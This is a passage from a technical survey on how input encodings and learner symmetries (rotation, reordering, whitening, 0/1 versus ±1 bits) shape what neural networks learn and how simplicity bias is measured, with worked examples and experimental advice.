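5. Run B had a specially chosen start, W₀Uᵀ. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, W₀Uᵀ has the same distribution as W₀. An ordinary random start on the rotated inputs therefore gives the same distribution of predictions.

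The later layers can have any structure. Training can use momentum, because momentum only adds up past gradients, each with the same factor Uᵀ. It can also use an L2 penalty, because the multiple of W that the penalty adds to the gradient becomes the same multiple of WUᵀ.

*Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. It proves that the predictions of such a network depend on its inputs only through their inner products, taken over all pairs of training and test inputs. Two encodings can therefore be compared by computing the table of inner products under each. If the tables match, the choice between the encodings does not affect the network's predictions.

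A network with rotation symmetry can still learn which direction in its inputs matters. *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues, 2021) used d-dimensional Gaussian inputs with labels that depended on a single coordinate. When training moved the weights a long way, the first layer's sensitivity to that coordinate, relative to the others, grew as the square root of the number of examples. When the weights barely moved, the network behaved like a fixed kernel and stayed equally sensitive in all directions. In ten dimensions, a hundred times more data is predicted to reduce the error by a factor of about 23 in the first case and 5 in the second. If the labels depended on some other direction, the network would learn that one equally well.

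### What breaks the rotation symmetry

An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights. The weights (1, 0) have a penalty of 1, but a 45-degree rotation turns them into about (0.71, 0.71) and raises the penalty to about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours functions that use few of the coordinates in the given encoding.

Adam, a standard optimiser for large networks, scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. A simplified version, SignGD, uses only the gradients' signs. If the gradient is (3, 1), SignGD steps along (1, 1). Rotating everything by 45 degrees changes the gradient to (1.4, 2.8), but SignGD still steps along (1, 1), whereas a step that had rotated with the data would point along (0, 1.4).

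DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, found that a small rotation of the data can change what a network learns. Their data formed three clusters in the plane, one with the first label and two with the second, and the best possible boundary between the labels was bent. Adam learned a bent boundary, while gradient descent learned a straight one. After they rotated the data by less than six degrees, Adam also learned a straight boundary, which was worse than gradient descent's. If straight boundaries count as simple, Adam had a weaker simplicity bias than gradient descent on the original data but not on the rotated data. DePavia and colleagues also proved that for every rotation angle other than a multiple of 90 degrees, SignGD makes the same switch on some data set of this type.

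Choosing new axes for the parameters restored the symmetry. These axes are the eigenvectors of a matrix formed by averaging the products of gradient components over many random parameter settings. They rotate with the data, so the boundary learned with Adam does too. Getting a bent boundary also required raising a small constant in Adam from its usual 10⁻⁸ to 3.

There is some evidence from larger networks. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a GPT-2 language model with 125 million parameters did significantly worse when Adam worked on randomly rotated parameters. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), rotations that mixed more of the parameters made performance worse, though ResNets, a family of image networks, were hardly affected. Both experiments rotated parameters throughout the network,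 so they show that Adam depends on the choice of parameter axes but don't measure how much the input encoding matters.

**Convolution.** A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position, so it matters which coordinates are neighbours. Li and colleagues constructed a task in which the label shows whether the squares of the first half of the coordinates add up to more than those of the second half. They prove that a learner with rotation symmetry, which must do equally well on every rotated version of this task, needs at least on the order of d² examples, where d is the number of coordinates. The number of examples a convolutional network needs does not grow with d. They also saw a gap on real photographs, with labels showing which of two colour channels was stronger.

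Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, isolated the effect of sharing weights. They trained two single-layer networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, to copy five-digit binary numbers. They used only even numbers for training, so the last digit was always 0. On odd numbers, the fully connected network was right 12% of the time and the convolutional network was right 100% of the time. The fully connected network never adjusted the weights connected to the last input digit, because an input of 0 makes the corresponding part of the gradient δxᵀ zero.

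**Changing 0/1 to ±1** moves the origin, which no rotation does, so the string 000 goes from the zero vector to (1, 1, 1). Ollivier (2015), in *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I*, trained a small network to reproduce a string of 50 bits, three-quarters of them ones, then repeated the training with the 0s and 1s swapped. The network learned more slowly after the swap because more of its inputs were 0, and the weights attached to those inputs did not update. Normalising the inputs removes the effect.

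### Renaming tokens

A transformer reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or single characters, each with an index number. It first looks up each token's row in a table of learned vectors called *embeddings*. This is the same as multiplying a one-hot vector by the table, so renumbering the tokens only reorders the one-hot coordinates.

The two-run argument also works here, with a reordering in place of the rotation. Run B starts with the rows of the table in the new order, so every token looks up the same vector as in run A. If the model also outputs tokens, the rows of its output layer are reordered in the same way. Each token's row receives the same gradient in both runs, and Adam makes the same update because it applies one rule to each parameter separately. Independent, identically distributed initial rows have the same distribution in any order, so a transformer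 trained from scratch has the same distribution of predictions after the renaming, apart from the new names.

Such a model can learn that 6 and 7 are neighbours only from how they appear in the data, not from their index numbers. Renaming the tokens can still change an LZ score computed from outputs in index order. The symmetry fails if the embeddings are pretrained. It also does not cover changes in tokenization, because writing 42 as two tokens instead of one changes the sequence itself.

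### A rule that symmetric learners cannot extend

Most people who learn that AA, GG and LL are good words and that AG, LM and GL are bad will conclude that YY is good and YZ is bad, even though they have seen neither Y nor Z. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, prove that many learners cannot draw this conclusion.

Let L(D, w) be the rating that a learner gives to the word w after training on the data D. Let τ be a transformation of words, and let τ(D) be the data with every word transformed and every rating kept. The theorem has two conditions:

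- L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), so τ is a symmetry of the learner.
- τ(D) = D, so τ leaves the training data unchanged.

It follows that L(D, τ(w)) = L(D, w). The proof takes one line:

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w)

The first equality follows from the second condition, and the second equality follows from the first condition. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (Tupper and Shahriari, 2016) proves the same result for the average ratings of a learner with random starts. Such a learner may rate YY above YZ by chance in a single run, but not on average over many runs.

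To apply the theorem, let τ swap Y and Z when they are the second letter of a word and change nothing else. No training word contains Y or Z, so τ(D) = D. Since τ turns YY into YZ, any learner with this symmetry gives both words the same rating. Whether a learner has this symmetry depends on the encoding. If the letters are one-hot vectors, τ swaps two coordinates, and if their codes are any other set of orthogonal vectors of equal length, τ is a reflection. If the codes overlap unevenly, so that Y's code overlaps more with A's than Z's does, no rotation or reflection can swap Y and Z while leaving A in place, and the theorem does not apply.

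Brugiapaglia and colleagues compared these cases by training networks with one, two and three hidden layers. The training set contained the 24 matching words from AA to XX and 48 random non-matching words, with Y and Z held out. Each letter's code had 26 coordinates. One version used one-hot codes, another used random orthogonal codes, and a third used random codes with three 1s and 23 zeros. They repeated everything 40 times with fresh training words and random codes.

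All the networks learned the training words almost perfectly. With one-hot and random orthogonal codes, their ratings of new words showed no sign of the matching rule. With codes that had three active bits per letter, the networks on average rated YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY, though the ratings were far from perfect. These codes reuse the same 26 bits across letters, so most of the bits in Y and Z had also appeared in training letters.

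The theory of Brugiapaglia and colleagues predicted the failure with one-hot codes but not the failure with random orthogonal codes, although they say it predicted both. They trained with Adam, which has the reordering symmetry but not the reflection symmetry that random orthogonal codes require, so the failure with those codes is an experimental finding.

This example shows that a rule with a shorter description isn't always more likely to be learned. The simple rule is that the letters match. A rival rule is that the letters match, except that Y must go with Z and Z with Y. Both rules fit the training words, and with one-hot codes the network is exactly as likely to learn one as the other. The rival has the same form as Goodman's "grue", since it agrees with the ordinary rule on everything seen so far.

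Transformers can learn the matching rule because they have fewer symmetries. A fully connected network has separate weights for the first and second letters, so swapping Y and Z in the second position alone makes no difference to it. A transformer uses one embedding table for both positions, so only a renaming applied to both is a symmetry. Such a renaming can turn YY into ZZ but never into YZ. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) proves that fully connected networks trained with SGD or Adam fail on unseen symbols, however much training data they have. It also proves that a very wide one-layer transformer succeeds given enough examples with enough different symbols, even if training adjusts only its final layer.

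In the kernel of a fully connected network, the similarity of two words depends only on how many positions hold the same letter in both, so AA has no similarity to either BB or BC. The transformer's kernel also depends on which positions within a word hold the same token, so it separates BB from BC whatever the letters are. Transformers still have trouble when the answer itself is an unseen symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that transformers with large embeddings fail even to copy such a symbol, and that adding one trainable parameter per attention head fixes this.

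### When a single coordinate is hard to learn

A function can depend on just one input coordinate and still be hard for a fully connected network. Warmuth and colleagues show this with *Hadamard matrices*, square tables of 1s and −1s with mutually orthogonal rows. The rows of a four-by-four example are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Each row is an input, and its label is the value of one coordinate, the same one for every row.

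Another encoding represents each integer from 0 to 7 by a row of an eight-by-eight Hadamard matrix. The row lists all eight products of the integer's binary bits, including the empty product, which is always 1. The functions high, odd and bit parity each equal a single coordinate in this encoding, so each has degree 1 and needs one weight, the minimum for a non-constant function.

A rotation removes this apparent simplicity. Each row of a d × d Hadamard matrix H has an inner product of d with itself and 0 with every other row. Multiplying by H/√d therefore turns the i-th row into √d times the i-th one-hot vector. A network with rotation symmetry can do no better on the original rows than on these scaled one-hot vectors.

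To turn this into a bound, Warmuth and colleagues take the first coordinate as the label and flip the sign of each row at random. The label still equals the first coordinate, but it is now a random sign. A rotation again turns the rows into one-hot vectors, the same ones whatever the signs. After k examples the network has no information about the other d − k labels, so its best prediction for each is 0, with a squared error of 1. The expected loss, averaged over all d inputs, is at least

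(d − k)/d = 1 − k/d

After 64 of 128 examples, the loss is still at least a half, and memorising the 64 labels would be enough to reach a half. The bound is 1 − k/(d − 1) if the signs stay fixed, the label can be any column except the constant one, and the rows come in random order.

The problem also arises when the inputs are not orthogonal. For Gaussian inputs the bound is (1 − k/d)², even though a method that checks the coordinates one at a time needs only one example, because only one coordinate equals the label. A fully connected network may be biased toward linear functions over more complicated ones, but because of its rotation symmetry it is no more biased toward x₁ than toward 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂.

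Warmuth and colleagues contrast this with a sparsely connected "spindly" network, in which each input has its own chain of two connections to the output. If both connections have weight u, the input's overall weight is w = u². Gradient descent changes u at a rate proportional to u, so w changes at a rate proportional to w. Weights that are already large grow fastest, which favours functions of a few coordinates. With d coordinates, the expected loss after k examples is about (log d)/k. For 1,024 coordinates, each 0 or 1, and 100 examples, that is roughly 0.07, while a fully connected network's loss is at least 0.23. The sparse network is also linear, so its advantage comes from how it treats the coordinates, not from an ability to compute more functions.

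### Learners that ignore more than rotations

Ordinary gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss most for a given numerical change in the parameters. The *natural gradient* instead measures the size of a step by how much it changes the network's output. Ollivier explains that this makes training insensitive to a wide class of changes in how the data and the network are written. Newton's method, which adjusts each step for the curvature of the loss, is unaffected only by *affine* changes (a linear map plus a shift), which include the change from 0/1 to ±1.

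Exact versions of both methods need a matrix with as many rows and columns as the network has parameters, which is impractical for large networks. Common shortcuts, such as keeping only the diagonal of the matrix, lose the symmetry. Ollivier's faster methods treat the incoming weights of each unit as a separate block, and two of them remain insensitive to affine changes in the signals a unit receives.

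Ollivier presents this insensitivity as an advantage, because good performance on one problem carries over to all its re-encoded versions. Wadia and colleagues show that it also has a drawback. They study *whitening*, a linear re-encoding that makes the input coordinates uncorrelated and equal in variance. Whitening is lossless, but it changes the inner products between examples, which are all that a fully connected first layer can use. If the training and test examples together don't outnumber the dimensions, whitening makes all the examples orthogonal and equally long, so they are one-hot vectors up to a rotation.

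The experiments support this. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, fully connected networks did no better than chance on whitened images when there were fewer images than dimensions. Even with about ten times as many images as dimensions, a 20% performance gap remained between whitened and unwhitened images. Whitening based on the training images alone did less harm but still gave worse results than no whitening. For linear models, Newton's method on the original data performed just like gradient descent on whitened data, as the theory predicts.

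Gradient descent learns high-variance directions first, and whitening removes this ordering by giving every direction the same variance. In a linear model, the weight on a direction with variance v has moved a fraction 1 − e^(−vt) of the way to its final value after training time t. At t = 3, a direction with variance 1 is 95% learned and one with variance 0.01 only 3%. If the high-variance directions carry the signal and the low-variance ones mostly noise, stopping at that point gives good predictions. After whitening, both directions are 95% learned at t = 3, so the model has fitted the noise along with the signal.

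Partial insensitivity to re-encoding can work better than full insensitivity or none. Wadia and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 10,240 of the photographs with different blends of gradient descent and a Newton-like method. Every blend reached its best validation loss in fewer steps than gradient descent did, and some intermediate blends also had a lower test loss.

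## Checking what published results on Boolean functions measured

The best-known evidence for simplicity bias comes from networks with only a few input bits, because researchers can write out the whole function such a network computes and score its complexity. Most of these studies keep both the learner's encoding and the measure's encoding fixed.

### Random networks with seven input bits

In their seven-bit experiment, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with two layers of 40 ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They gave the network inputs of 0s and 1s and computed the LZ count on its 128 outputs, listed in the numerical order of the input strings. The measure is therefore based on the same seven bits that the network received, because those bits set the order of the list.

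The functions that appeared often were all simple. The frequencies in ten billion random draws fitted a rule in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r ln N), where N = 2¹²⁸ is the number of functions. The rule gives the most common function a probability of about 1%, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all functions were equally likely. It also implies that probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion draws can check only the top eight or so of those. The theoretical bound on P(f) describes what a bias would look like if a network had one, but it doesn't show that a network is biased.

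Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the bias by drawing a network's weights from Gaussians with standard deviations from 1 to 8. The network had ten layers of 40 units with tanh activations. With a standard deviation of 1, the drawn functions were spread almost evenly over the range of LZ scores, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K while the probability of each one falls roughly as 2^(−K). With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but a typical draw was complex because complex functions are so much more numerous.

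They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts for each target. The strongly biased network usually learned a function simpler than the target, and the weakly biased one usually learned a more complex one. They gave both networks the same bits and scored both with the same LZ count, so a quirk of the measure can't explain why the strongly biased network made fewer errors on simple targets. But a "simple target" here means one with a low LZ score when its inputs are written in these particular bits.

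### What agreement between measures can test

An obvious objection is that LZ complexity might be a peculiar choice. Mingard and colleagues reply that other measures give similar results, so there is "nothing fundamental about this particular choice". Valle Pérez and colleagues had compared LZ with four alternatives, all of which correlated with it and with how often a function appeared:

- *Boolean expression complexity* is the number of operations in a short logical formula for the function.
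- *Generalisation complexity* is the fraction of single-bit flips that change the output, plus the same fraction for flips of two bits at once.
- The *critical sample ratio* is the fraction of inputs at which at least one single-bit flip changes the output.
- Entropy depends only on label balance.

Testing whether an integer from 0 to 127 is odd requires only the last bit if the integer is written in binary, but the parity of all seven bits if it is written in Gray code.

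| Measure | What it reads | Odd, binary input | Odd, Gray-code input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZ complexity | Outputs in numerical order of the strings | 21 | 91 |
| Boolean expression complexity | A formula in the seven bits | 0 | 447 |
| Generalisation complexity | Flips of one or two bits | 0.43 | 1 |
| Critical sample ratio | Flips of one bit | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy | Number of inputs with each label | 1 | 1 |

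(The formula for the parity of seven bits, written as an OR of ANDs, needs 64 terms with six ANDs each, plus 63 ORs to join them, which makes 447.)

The task is simple in binary and complex in Gray code by all of the top three measures. They change together because they are all computed from the bits that the network receives. Their agreement is good evidence that the published result doesn't depend on the details of LZ compression, but it isn't evidence that the result would hold under another encoding. The critical sample ratio is even less informative, since it is at its maximum for a function that only copies one bit.

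Unlike the other measures, entropy stays the same under any lossless re-encoding. It is also the only part of the LZ result guaranteed to hold when the measure uses a different encoding. If the 128 inputs are listed in a random order, any function with 64 ones produces a random string with 64 ones. Averaged over all orders, a function's LZ score therefore depends only on its label balance.

The same thing happens if a fully connected network receives one-hot inputs, because any reshuffling of the integers is then a symmetry. "Odd" would be as likely as any other of the 2.4 × 10³⁷ evenly split functions, so it would almost certainly not appear in a sample of ten billion.

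Label balance doesn't explain all of the published bias. The errors that Valle Pérez and colleagues measured also rose with LZ complexity among targets whose labels were evenly split, so these networks do favour functions that are simple in terms of the bits they receive.

Both groups also measured the critical sample ratio on samples of 1,000 photographs or handwritten digits. This is the fraction of images for which a small change to the pixels can change the label. The network receives those same pixels, so the measure and the network again use the same encoding.

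### A perceptron with inputs of 0/1 or ±1

Even the choice of which numbers represent the bits can completely change a simplicity bias. The clearest example is the *perceptron*, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total is positive. Many perceptrons also add a constant to the total, called a bias term (unrelated to simplicity bias), but the one considered here does not.

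With inputs of 1 and −1, every string x has an opposite, −x, and w·(−x) = −(w·x). If the total for one is positive, the total for the other is negative, so exactly one of the two gets the label 1. (A total of exactly zero has probability zero if the weights come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian.) All the strings divide into such pairs, so the perceptron labels exactly half of them 1, whatever its weights are.

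*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* proves that, with inputs of 0 and 1, the number of strings labelled 1 is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The result holds for any continuous weight distribution that is symmetric under sign flips. The proof fixes the absolute values of the weights and varies only their signs.

1. Let the size of a set of coordinates be the sum of the absolute values of their weights, and let P be the set of coordinates with positive weights.
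2. Take a string x and let A be the set of coordinates where it has a 1. The total w·x is the size of the part of A inside P minus the size of the part outside P.
3. Let B be the set of coordinates that belong to exactly one of A and P. Its size is the size of P minus w·x. So x gets the label 1 exactly when B is smaller than P.
4. As x runs through all the strings, B runs through all the sets of coordinates, once each. The number of strings labelled 1 is therefore the number of sets smaller than P.
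5. The 2ⁿ sets almost surely have different sizes, so each choice of signs gives P a different rank, from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. All choices of signs are equally likely, and so are all the counts.

For two bits and weights of absolute value 1 and 2, the signs (−, −), (+, −), (−, +) and (+, +) give counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

Each count of strings labeled 1 is equally likely, but fewer functions have unbalanced counts, so an individual unbalanced function tends to be much more likely than a balanced one. With five bits, the function that always outputs 0 has probability 1/32. The 370 functions that label half of the strings 1 share the same total probability, so each is on average 370 times less likely than the constant. With ±1 inputs, this difference can't arise because every function the perceptron computes is evenly split.

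The difference comes from a hidden bias term. If x is a 0/1 input and z = 1 − 2x is its ±1 version, then

w·x = ½(Σᵢ wᵢ − w·z)

so the 0/1 perceptron behaves like a ±1 perceptron with the sum of the weights as its bias term (and the signs of the weights reversed). In other words, the encoding supplies the constant that the architecture left out.

The same paper calls the ±1 case a singular exception. That is fair for larger networks, where adding ReLU layers or a sufficiently variable bias term quickly restored the preference for unbalanced functions. Even in the ±1 perceptron, the more likely functions tended to have lower LZ complexity, which label balance could not explain. But the theorem about equal counts applies to perceptrons with 0/1 inputs, so quoting it for perceptrons in general is wrong for ±1 inputs, a very common encoding.

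### One quantum network with four encodings

Few studies change the learner's encoding while holding the measure fixed. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (Pointing, 2024) does this for quantum neural networks. The state of k qubits (quantum bits) is a list of 2^k numbers called amplitudes. An encoder writes the input into this state, an adjustable circuit transforms the state, and the sign of a measured average gives the label. For each encoder, Pointing drew 100,000 random circuit settings, using five-bit inputs, and computed the LZ complexity and entropy of the resulting functions.

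| Encoder | How a bit string enters | Bias found | Computes all 256 three-bit functions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | One amplitude is 1, the rest are 0 | None | Yes |
| Random ReLU | Basis encoding, then a random transformation and a ReLU | Towards unbalanced labels | Yes |
| ZZ feature map | Angles set by single bits and pairs of bits | Towards unbalanced labels, and towards parity | Yes |
| Amplitude | The bits themselves become amplitudes | Towards low LZ complexity | No |

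Basis encoding is equivalent to one-hot encoding, because five qubits have 32 amplitudes and each five-bit string sets a different one to 1 and the rest to 0. The usual similarity for quantum states is the squared overlap, which is 1 between a string and itself and 0 between different strings. This corresponds to b = 0 in the earlier formula for one-hot inputs, so every labelling has the same kernel norm, including the constant ones. *Pointing* proves that a circuit able to compute every function has no bias under this encoding. When trained on 16 of the 32 inputs, the circuit was wrong on about half of the others. It was trained by trying random settings until one fitted. For an unbiased learner, each try has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of fitting all 16 labels, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measured error.

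The same formula may explain why the random ReLU encoder favours unbalanced labels. The random transformation sends each string to a random direction, and the ReLU then sets negative numbers to zero. Any two encoded strings therefore overlap by a roughly similar positive amount, so b is positive and label balance determines the norm. An LZ plot alone would have been misleading, since functions with low LZ complexity were more likely under this encoder too. Only the entropy scores and training results showed that the encoder did poorly on simple functions with evenly split labels, such as 0101…01. The ZZ feature map had the same weakness, but it generalised well on parity, which has high LZ complexity.

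Amplitude encoding came closest to the bias of an ordinary network, but it prevents the circuit from computing some functions, such as the parity of three bits, χ = x₁x₂x₃. The measured average is quadratic in the amplitudes, so its sign is the sign of some polynomial p of degree at most 2 in the bits. If p had the same sign as χ, then p·χ would never be negative and would sometimes be positive, so its sum over the eight strings would be positive. But that sum is eight times the coefficient of x₁x₂x₃ in p, which is zero. With four bits, at least 5,612 of the 65,536 functions are impossible for the circuit to compute.

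Pointing concludes that ordinary deep networks have an inherent simplicity bias, while quantum networks get theirs from the encoding. The evidence for the claim about quantum networks is strong, but the claim about ordinary networks is doubtful because they also have an encoding, and this comparison used a favourable one, the raw bits. With one-hot inputs, an ordinary fully connected network would keep only a bias related to label balance. A fairer conclusion is that both kinds of network depend on their encoding, and that researchers are used to giving ordinary networks a good one.

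### The preference for low-degree solutions

Other results concern how trained networks behave on kinds of input they have never seen. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, trained networks on all inputs except those with a particular pattern. Many functions then fit the data perfectly and differ only on the missing inputs. Abbe and colleagues found that several kinds of model learn the function with the lowest *degree profile*. This profile lists the total squared coefficients at each degree of the function's polynomial, starting from the highest. Profiles are compared in order, like words in a dictionary, so a model first minimises the total at the highest degree, then at the next highest, and so on.

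Their example is a majority vote of three people, with votes of 1 and −1, in which the first two voters never both vote −1 during training. Majority has degree 3, but on the training data it is identical to

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2

which has degree 2. The learner picks this function instead. If the first two voters do both vote −1 and the third votes 1, it outputs 1, although the majority is −1.

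Abbe and colleagues prove that *random feature models* (networks with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained) and two kinds of linear network tend towards low-degree solutions. The proof for random feature models assumes that the target depends on only a few of its many input coordinates. In experiments, transformers that read the whole input at once also tended towards low-degree solutions, but very large learning rates led to more high-degree terms.

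Degree suits these learners better than LZ complexity in one respect. Rotating a set of points, or applying any other invertible linear map to them, doesn't change the degree of the lowest-degree polynomial that fits them, so the measure respects the rotation symmetry of a fully connected network. A non-linear re-encoding such as Gray code can change the degree.

Suppose a low-degree learner sees only the integers 0, 1, 2 and 3, with labels 0, 0, 1 and 1, and then has to label 4 to 7. In binary, the first bit is constant during training and the label equals the second bit. The lowest-degree solution is x₂, so the learner labels 6 and 7 with a 1, and 4 and 5 with a 0. In Gray code, the first bit is also constant and the label again equals the second bit. The lowest-degree solution is now g₂, which is x₁x₂ in binary coordinates, and the learner labels 4 and 5 with a 1, and 6 and 7 with a 0.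 The two learners had the same examples and the same preference for low degree, and they disagree about every new integer. (The theorem for random feature models needs many extra irrelevant bits, but adding them doesn't change the example.)

The preference for low-degree solutions can also disappear when the coordinates take more than two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, consider multiplying two numbers when at least one of them is always 1 during training. Then (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) = 0, so x₁x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 1 on the training data. A low-degree learner would learn x₁ + x₂ − 1 and give 6 for 3 × 4. Random feature models do learn this function with ±1 inputs. With ordinary integers, some random feature models and transformers learned higher-degree solutions.

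In a smaller example, the target is the constant 1, the first coordinate is always 1 during training, and each of the other coordinates takes at least three values. The constant has degree 0 and fits the training data perfectly, but a random feature model with activation (1 + x)² converges to 0.4x₁ + 0.6 as the number of features and then the number of coordinates grow. At x₁ = −1 it therefore outputs 0.2 instead of 1. The proof for ±1 inputs relies on terms of different degree not interacting in the kernel, but they can interact when coordinates take three or more values.

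Pushkin and colleagues could restore the preference for low-degree solutions by encoding the q possible values of a coordinate as equally spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane. For two values, those points are 1 and −1. With this encoding, random feature models again learn the lowest-degree solution for a wide range of activations. Pushkin and colleagues could also restore the preference without re-encoding, by making the random weights of the features extremely small. So a preference for low degree depends on the numbers that stand for the symbols, the activation and the scale of the weights, and ±1 bits are a favourable case.

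### Questions to ask of a paper

These are the things to look for in a paper that reports a bias towards simple Boolean functions.

- What numbers does the network receive, and does it have a bias term? "Binary inputs" could mean 0/1 or ±1.
- What does the measure read? For LZ complexity, the paper has to give the order of the list, or nobody can reproduce the score.
- If several measures agree, does any of them read something other than the network's own inputs?
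- Does the effect remain among functions with the same label balance?
- Does the measure give equal scores to functions that must be equally likely by symmetry? A fully connected network with identically distributed weights is equally likely to copy any one of its seven input bits, yet copying the first or last bit has an LZ complexity of 21, and copying any of the other five has 28.
- Where did the training targets come from? Valle Pérez and colleagues drew many of theirs by randomly sampling the same network, which favours functions that suit it. On truly random targets, the network did no better than guessing.
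- Did anyone change the learner's encoding and keep the measure fixed, or the reverse? If not, the result is about a network and an encoding together, and it may not hold for the same network with different inputs.

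## Running a re-encoding experiment on images, signals and tables

A re-encoding experiment trains the same kind of learner on the same task under two or more encodings and compares the results. A new encoding usually also changes other things, such as the magnitude and number of the input values and the best learning rate. Any of these can produce a difference that looks like an effect of the encoding.

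### The procedure

1. Fix the task and the data. Every encoding should get the same items, the same labels and the same split into training, validation and test sets, or one of them may receive easier examples. If an encoding has settings that come from the data, such as the edges of bins, compute them from the training items alone. Otherwise information about the test items leaks into the inputs.
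2. Change only the encoding, and check that distinct inputs stay distinct. A poor result from a lossy encoding would reveal nothing about what the network finds simple.
3. Match the scale and dimension of the inputs. Larger numbers act like a higher learning rate, and the winning encoding may owe its success to that.
4. Tune the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the sizes of the layers) separately for each encoding, with the same number of trials. Otherwise the experiment favours whichever encoding the settings happen to suit.
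5. Include a re-encoding that the learner cannot notice, as a control. For a fully connected network trained with SGD from Gaussian weights, a random rotation will do. With Adam, use a reordering of the coordinates. If the control changes the results by more than random variation, there is a mistake in the set-up. If it doesn't, its spread shows how big a difference has to be before it means anything.
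6. Report how many examples or training steps each encoding needs to reach a given accuracy, because a single final score can hide a large difference. Wadia and colleagues expect whitening to do very little harm once the examples far outnumber the dimensions, so a comparison on a huge data set could miss an effect that is drastic on a small one.

If researchers also measure the complexity of the learned functions, the encoding used for that measurement has to stay fixed. For an LZ count, that means listing the same items in the same order every time.

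The third step requires calculating how input scale affects the first layer's learning rate. Wadia and colleagues show that an SGD step of size η on an input x changes the first layer's output for another input x′ by −η(x·x′)δ, where δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the first layer's output for x. Multiplying all inputs by 10 therefore multiplies the first layer's effective learning rate by 100.

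The starting weights also matter. Experimenters often give them variance 1/d, where d is the number of input coordinates, so each first-layer unit starts with an output of variance |x|²/d. This variance is 1 for any number of ±1 bits, but 1/1,000 for one-hot vectors with 1,000 coordinates. Multiplying those vectors by √1,000 brings it back to 1. Padding vectors with zeros doesn't change their inner products, so for a fully connected network trained with SGD, the number of coordinates matters only through the variance of the starting weights, which the experimenter can set by hand. In other architectures, longer inputs can mean more parameters or longer sequences, and the experimenter should report both.

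### Five encodings of photographs

Zilly and colleagues compared five encodings on three tasks: recognising seven emotions in photographs of faces, sorting photographs of groceries into 25 categories, and estimating the roll, pitch and yaw of a racing drone from its camera. The drone's images were greyscale, so the two encodings that recombine colours did not apply to them.

| Encoding | How it writes an image | Result |
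|---|---|---|
| RGB | Red, green and blue values for each pixel | Among the best |
| YCbCr | One brightness and two colour values for each pixel | Among the best |
| PREC | Colour channels recombined to make them less correlated | Middle |
| Block DCT | Strengths of cosine waves within each 8 × 8 block | Middle |
| DCT | Strengths of cosine waves across the whole image | Worst |

For each encoding, Zilly and colleagues ran an automatic search over fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets, using the same range of settings for all encodings of a data set. They evaluated 5,753 networks, of which 3,702 finished training. Many of the others ran out of memory or shrank the image until it was smaller than the next layer's filter. The search recorded a large made-up loss for each crash, and they leave open how much this affected the search.

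They warn that results varied so much with the hyperparameters that poor tuning could have reversed the conclusion. Someone tuning by hand who happened to pick a bad network for RGB might have concluded that the full cosine transform was better on all three data sets.

The full cosine transform should hurt a convolutional network, because the network's filters combine neighbouring coordinates, and under this encoding neighbouring coordinates are similar frequencies instead of nearby parts of the picture. The result is more surprising for a fully connected network, because the normalised cosine transform only rotates the pixel values. However, Zilly and colleagues used Adam and uniform starting weights, so training need not be exactly symmetric under rotation.

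Their results suggest that scale also mattered. They used ridge regression, which fits a linear function with an L2 penalty on the weights, as a rough stand-in for a fully connected network. A rotation cannot change how well ridge regression fits its training data. But the training loss on the groceries was about 2 × 10⁻⁸ with RGB and 0.1 with the full cosine transform, so the transformed inputs must have differed from the pixels in scale, at least in some directions. The experiment is good evidence that this version of the cosine transform is a bad input for these networks, but it can't separate the effect of using frequencies from the effect of scale.

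The same regressions also produced a complexity score meant to predict which encoding would work best, with higher scores being better. The score rises when the fitted weights vary more between batches of 256 images, which Zilly and colleagues interpret as the weights containing less information about the data. By this score alone, the full cosine transform ranked first on every data set, but they disregarded its scores because the regression had fitted the training data too poorly. For the remaining encodings, the score correlated with the ten best losses from the search, though this covers only ten combinations of data set and encoding.

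The score also depends on the input's units. According to its formula, dividing every pixel value by 10 multiplies the variance of the weights by 100, which improves the score. But a network would learn exactly as before if its learning rate and starting weights were suitably adjusted.

### Images as file bytes

In *Bytes Are All You Need*, Horton, Mehta and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer called ByteFormer to classify photographs from the bytes of their image files, without decoding them into pixels. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

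| File format | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw bytes, the three colours of each pixel together | 77.06% |
| Raw bytes, one colour at a time | 74.65% |
| TIFF (raw bytes plus a header) | 77.33% |
| PNG (differences between neighbouring pixels) | 74.94% |
| JPEG (compressed) | 65.92% |

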